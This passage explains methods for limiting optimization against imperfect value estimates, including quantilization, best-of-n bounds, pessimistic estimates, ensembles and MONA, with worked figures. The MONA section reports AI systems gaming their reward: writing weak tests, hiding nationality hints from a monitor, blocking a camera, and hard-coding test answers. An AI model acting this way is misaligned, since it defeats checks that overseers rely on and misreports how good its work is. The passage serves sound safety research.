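A designer can accept that the estimate has errors and search less hard for high values. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, announced a method for this called quantilization, by the institute's Jessica Taylor. It starts from a base distribution, such as the actions that people take in the same situation. *When to use quantilization* defines a q-quantilizer as a system that picks a random action from the top share q of that distribution, ranked by estimated value.

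Let D(a) be the base probability of action a and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. Keeping only a share q of the distribution makes an action at most 1/q times as likely as before, so

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

If every action has a hidden cost that is never negative, then

average cost under Q ≤ (average cost under D) / q

Suppose one in a thousand actions drawn from the base distribution causes a disaster. A quantilizer that samples from the top 1% of actions then causes a disaster with probability at most 0.001 / 0.01 = 0.1. It reaches this limit if the value estimate ranks every disastrous action in the top 1%. A system that always took the highest-rated action could cause a disaster every time. If the quantilizer samples from only the top 0.1% (q = 0.001), the limit rises to 1 and no longer gives any protection.

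The limit holds however the estimate goes wrong, so it also covers blind spots that nobody has found. But the designer needs a base distribution that is already safe enough, because if 2% of the base actions were disastrous, the top 1% could all be disastrous. *Embedded Agency* asks where a safe enough distribution would come from.

Quantilization gives weaker protection over long plans. If a system quantilizes ten choices in a row at q = 0.5, a particular sequence of choices can become 2^10, or 1,024, times as likely, and so could a harm that depends on the whole sequence.

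Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examines what happens when the estimate can be too low as well as too high. The true value of an action is its estimate plus a hidden part. If the hidden part averages at least −k over the base actions and is never above c, then

average true value ≥ average estimate − k/q − c(1 − q)/q

With k = 0.001, q = 0.01 and c = 0, the shortfall can reach 0.1, as before. If c is 0.01, it can reach 1.09, because 99% of the base actions might each be 0.01 better than estimated, hiding a loss of 1.09 on each of the rest. If the hidden part has no upper limit, only plain imitation of the base actions has a guarantee.

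Carey also tried quantilization in three simulated tasks where the reward was a poor guide to the real goal. In one, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, although the goal was to stay up and move forward. The quantilizers learned from the human demonstrations with the highest rewards. In all three tasks, they did better at the real goal than systems that maximized the reward. In the hopping task, learning from the top 1% of demonstrations also worked much better than imitating all of them. In the other two tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation, including in the only task where the theory gave a guarantee.

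*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) predicts that limiting the amount of optimization would reduce performance too much, because it would restrict a system's good plans along with its bad ones.

### What best-of-n can guarantee

Best-of-n sampling has a similar limit. It makes any response at most n times as likely, so choosing the best of 100 can raise an average hidden cost of 0.001 to at most 0.1. A second limit applies to the error in the estimate. Let ε be the root mean square error over the base responses, which is the square root of the average squared error. A standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz) then gives

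average error of the chosen response ≤ ε · n / √(2n − 1)

An example shows how tight this bound is. Suppose an evaluator is exactly right except about one response in a million, which it overrates by 0.98 and always ranks first. Its ε is 0.00098.

| Responses compared (n) | Limit on the average error | Actual average error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.007 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.69 | 0.62 |

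When n is small, the evaluator is much safer than the limit implies, but when n is a million, the limit is nearly exact. ε is hard to measure because random tests seldom find such a rare error.

A tester can still use the number of responses examined to limit the estimated risk. If 30,000 random responses include no serious error, the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 10,000. If so, choosing the best of 100 responses leads to a serious error at most 1% of the time, but choosing the best of 10,000 could do so most of the time.

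### Pessimistic estimates and ensembles

A designer can also rank options by a cautious estimate. Suppose L(a) is always a lower bound on the true value of option a. If the system picks the option with the highest L, its true value is at least that bound, no matter how many options the system compared. However, the system passes over good options it knows little about.

The guarantee requires the bounds on all the options to hold at the same time. If each is correct 95% of the time, about 50 of 1,000 bounds will be too high, and the search will favour those options. For a 95% chance that all 1,000 hold, a designer who assumes normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.05 must subtract about 0.19 from each estimate instead of 0.08. For a million options, the deduction is about 0.27, which is still too small to protect against a blind spot where the estimate is wrong by 0.98.

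Disagreement within an ensemble, a group of separately trained networks, can reveal some larger errors. Suppose five networks value one plan at 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.50 and 0.45, and all value another between 0.68 and 0.72. The first plan has the higher average, 0.76, but ranking by the lowest value picks the second. The low values may be mistaken, in which case the designer has rejected the better plan.

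An ensemble of KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo could agree on a wrong evaluation of rings, because all four share that error. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* adds that an optimizer can combine tricks aimed at different networks. It recommends instead using several different kinds of test, such as attacks on the system and inspection of its internal workings, and treating a failure on any one as a warning. Three tests that each miss a problem 10% of the time will all miss it only once in a thousand if they are independent, but could all miss it 10% of the time if they share the same weakness.

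### Checking against real outcomes

A designer can carry out some of the chosen plans and see how they turn out. If 300 independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below 1% with 95% confidence, since 0.99^300 is about 0.05. This bound holds whether the errors come from noise, blind spots or anything else.

The trials must use plans that the system selected with its full search, just as testing how KataGo handles rings of stones requires games in which an opponent builds them. Developers who use the results to choose among systems need new trials to evaluate the chosen system without selection bias.

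Checking value estimates against actual outcomes is slow when each trial takes months, and unacceptable when a failure would be irreversible. The system may also be able to influence how outcomes are measured.

### Short steps and a trusted judge

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, built three tasks in which a system could gain reward by interfering with its own evaluation:

- A language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write correct but very simple tests, which bad code could pass.
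- A language model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten text. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the correct answer. The model learned to hint at it through the tone of the summary, which a monitor failed to detect.
- A simulated agent earned a point for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ended the task when it detected the box. The agent learned to block the camera with one box so that it could push in both.

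Each trick takes at least two steps, and the early step pays off only through a later reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such steps because it chooses the action a in state s that maximizes

immediate reward + expected future reward

Farquhar and colleagues' method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), maximizes

immediate reward + a judge's approval of the action

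The judge predicts how useful the action will be later, without seeing what follows. Later rewards never affect the training of the earlier step, so the system has no incentive to set up a trick whose reward the judge does not foresee.

MONA prevented the tricks in all three tasks. In the programming task, it earned less measured reward than ordinary training, but its code did better on separate, good tests. In the loan task, its score was close to the best achievable without using nationality. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the applicants' nationalities, the ordinary model's performance fell sharply and MONA's did not.

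The drawback of MONA is that the system is unlikely to learn good strategies that the judge cannot recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. In early 2025 they advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, which they thought developers could still monitor and correct.

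The judge's approval is also an estimate of long-run value, so every reason for distrusting such estimates applies to it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA system still has an incentive to influence the current approval, for example by making a bad action look promising. It can also cheat within a single step. In the programming task, it could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. MONA helps because the system optimizes against the judge only one step at a time, and a designer can make the steps small enough for the judge to assess.

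Using real outcomes to make the judge more accurate can undo this protection. In one version of the loan task, approval depended on the decision a frozen copy of the model made from the summary. The model again learned to hint at nationality, because the hints improved those decisions. A prediction market could fail in the same way if traders noticed the hints and correctly forecast a high reward. Designers may therefore do better to leave real outcomes out of the approval and use them to audit the finished system.

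In the camera task, Farquhar and colleagues also varied how many steps ahead the agent optimized. Optimizing further ahead made up for a less accurate judge, but optimizing too far ahead brought back the tampering. Even with a very inaccurate judge, some intermediate number of steps gave good results without tampering.

### Questions to ask before relying on an estimate

The same estimate can be reliable for one purpose and unreliable for another. The table compares two cases, a person using KataGo to review a game between two people and a developer using a reward model to train a language model.

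| Question | KataGo reviewing a human game | A reward model in training |
|---|---|---|
| What led to this state? | Two people trying to beat each other | Training that raises the reward model's own score |
| How many alternatives did the estimate help to reject? | None, since the players chose the moves | Possibly millions of responses |
| Are true values this high common? | Yes, many positions are clearly won | Less so as the task gets harder |
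| Do the tests cover states selected this strongly? | Ordinary games are a fair test | Only if people grade responses from the trained model |
| Can the system influence the check? | No | Yes, by producing answers that persuade the graders |
| What does a large error cost? | A misleading lesson | Bad answers for many users |

Someone reviewing a human game can usually rely on KataGo's value estimate, but if the game contains a large ring of stones, they should count its liberties themselves.
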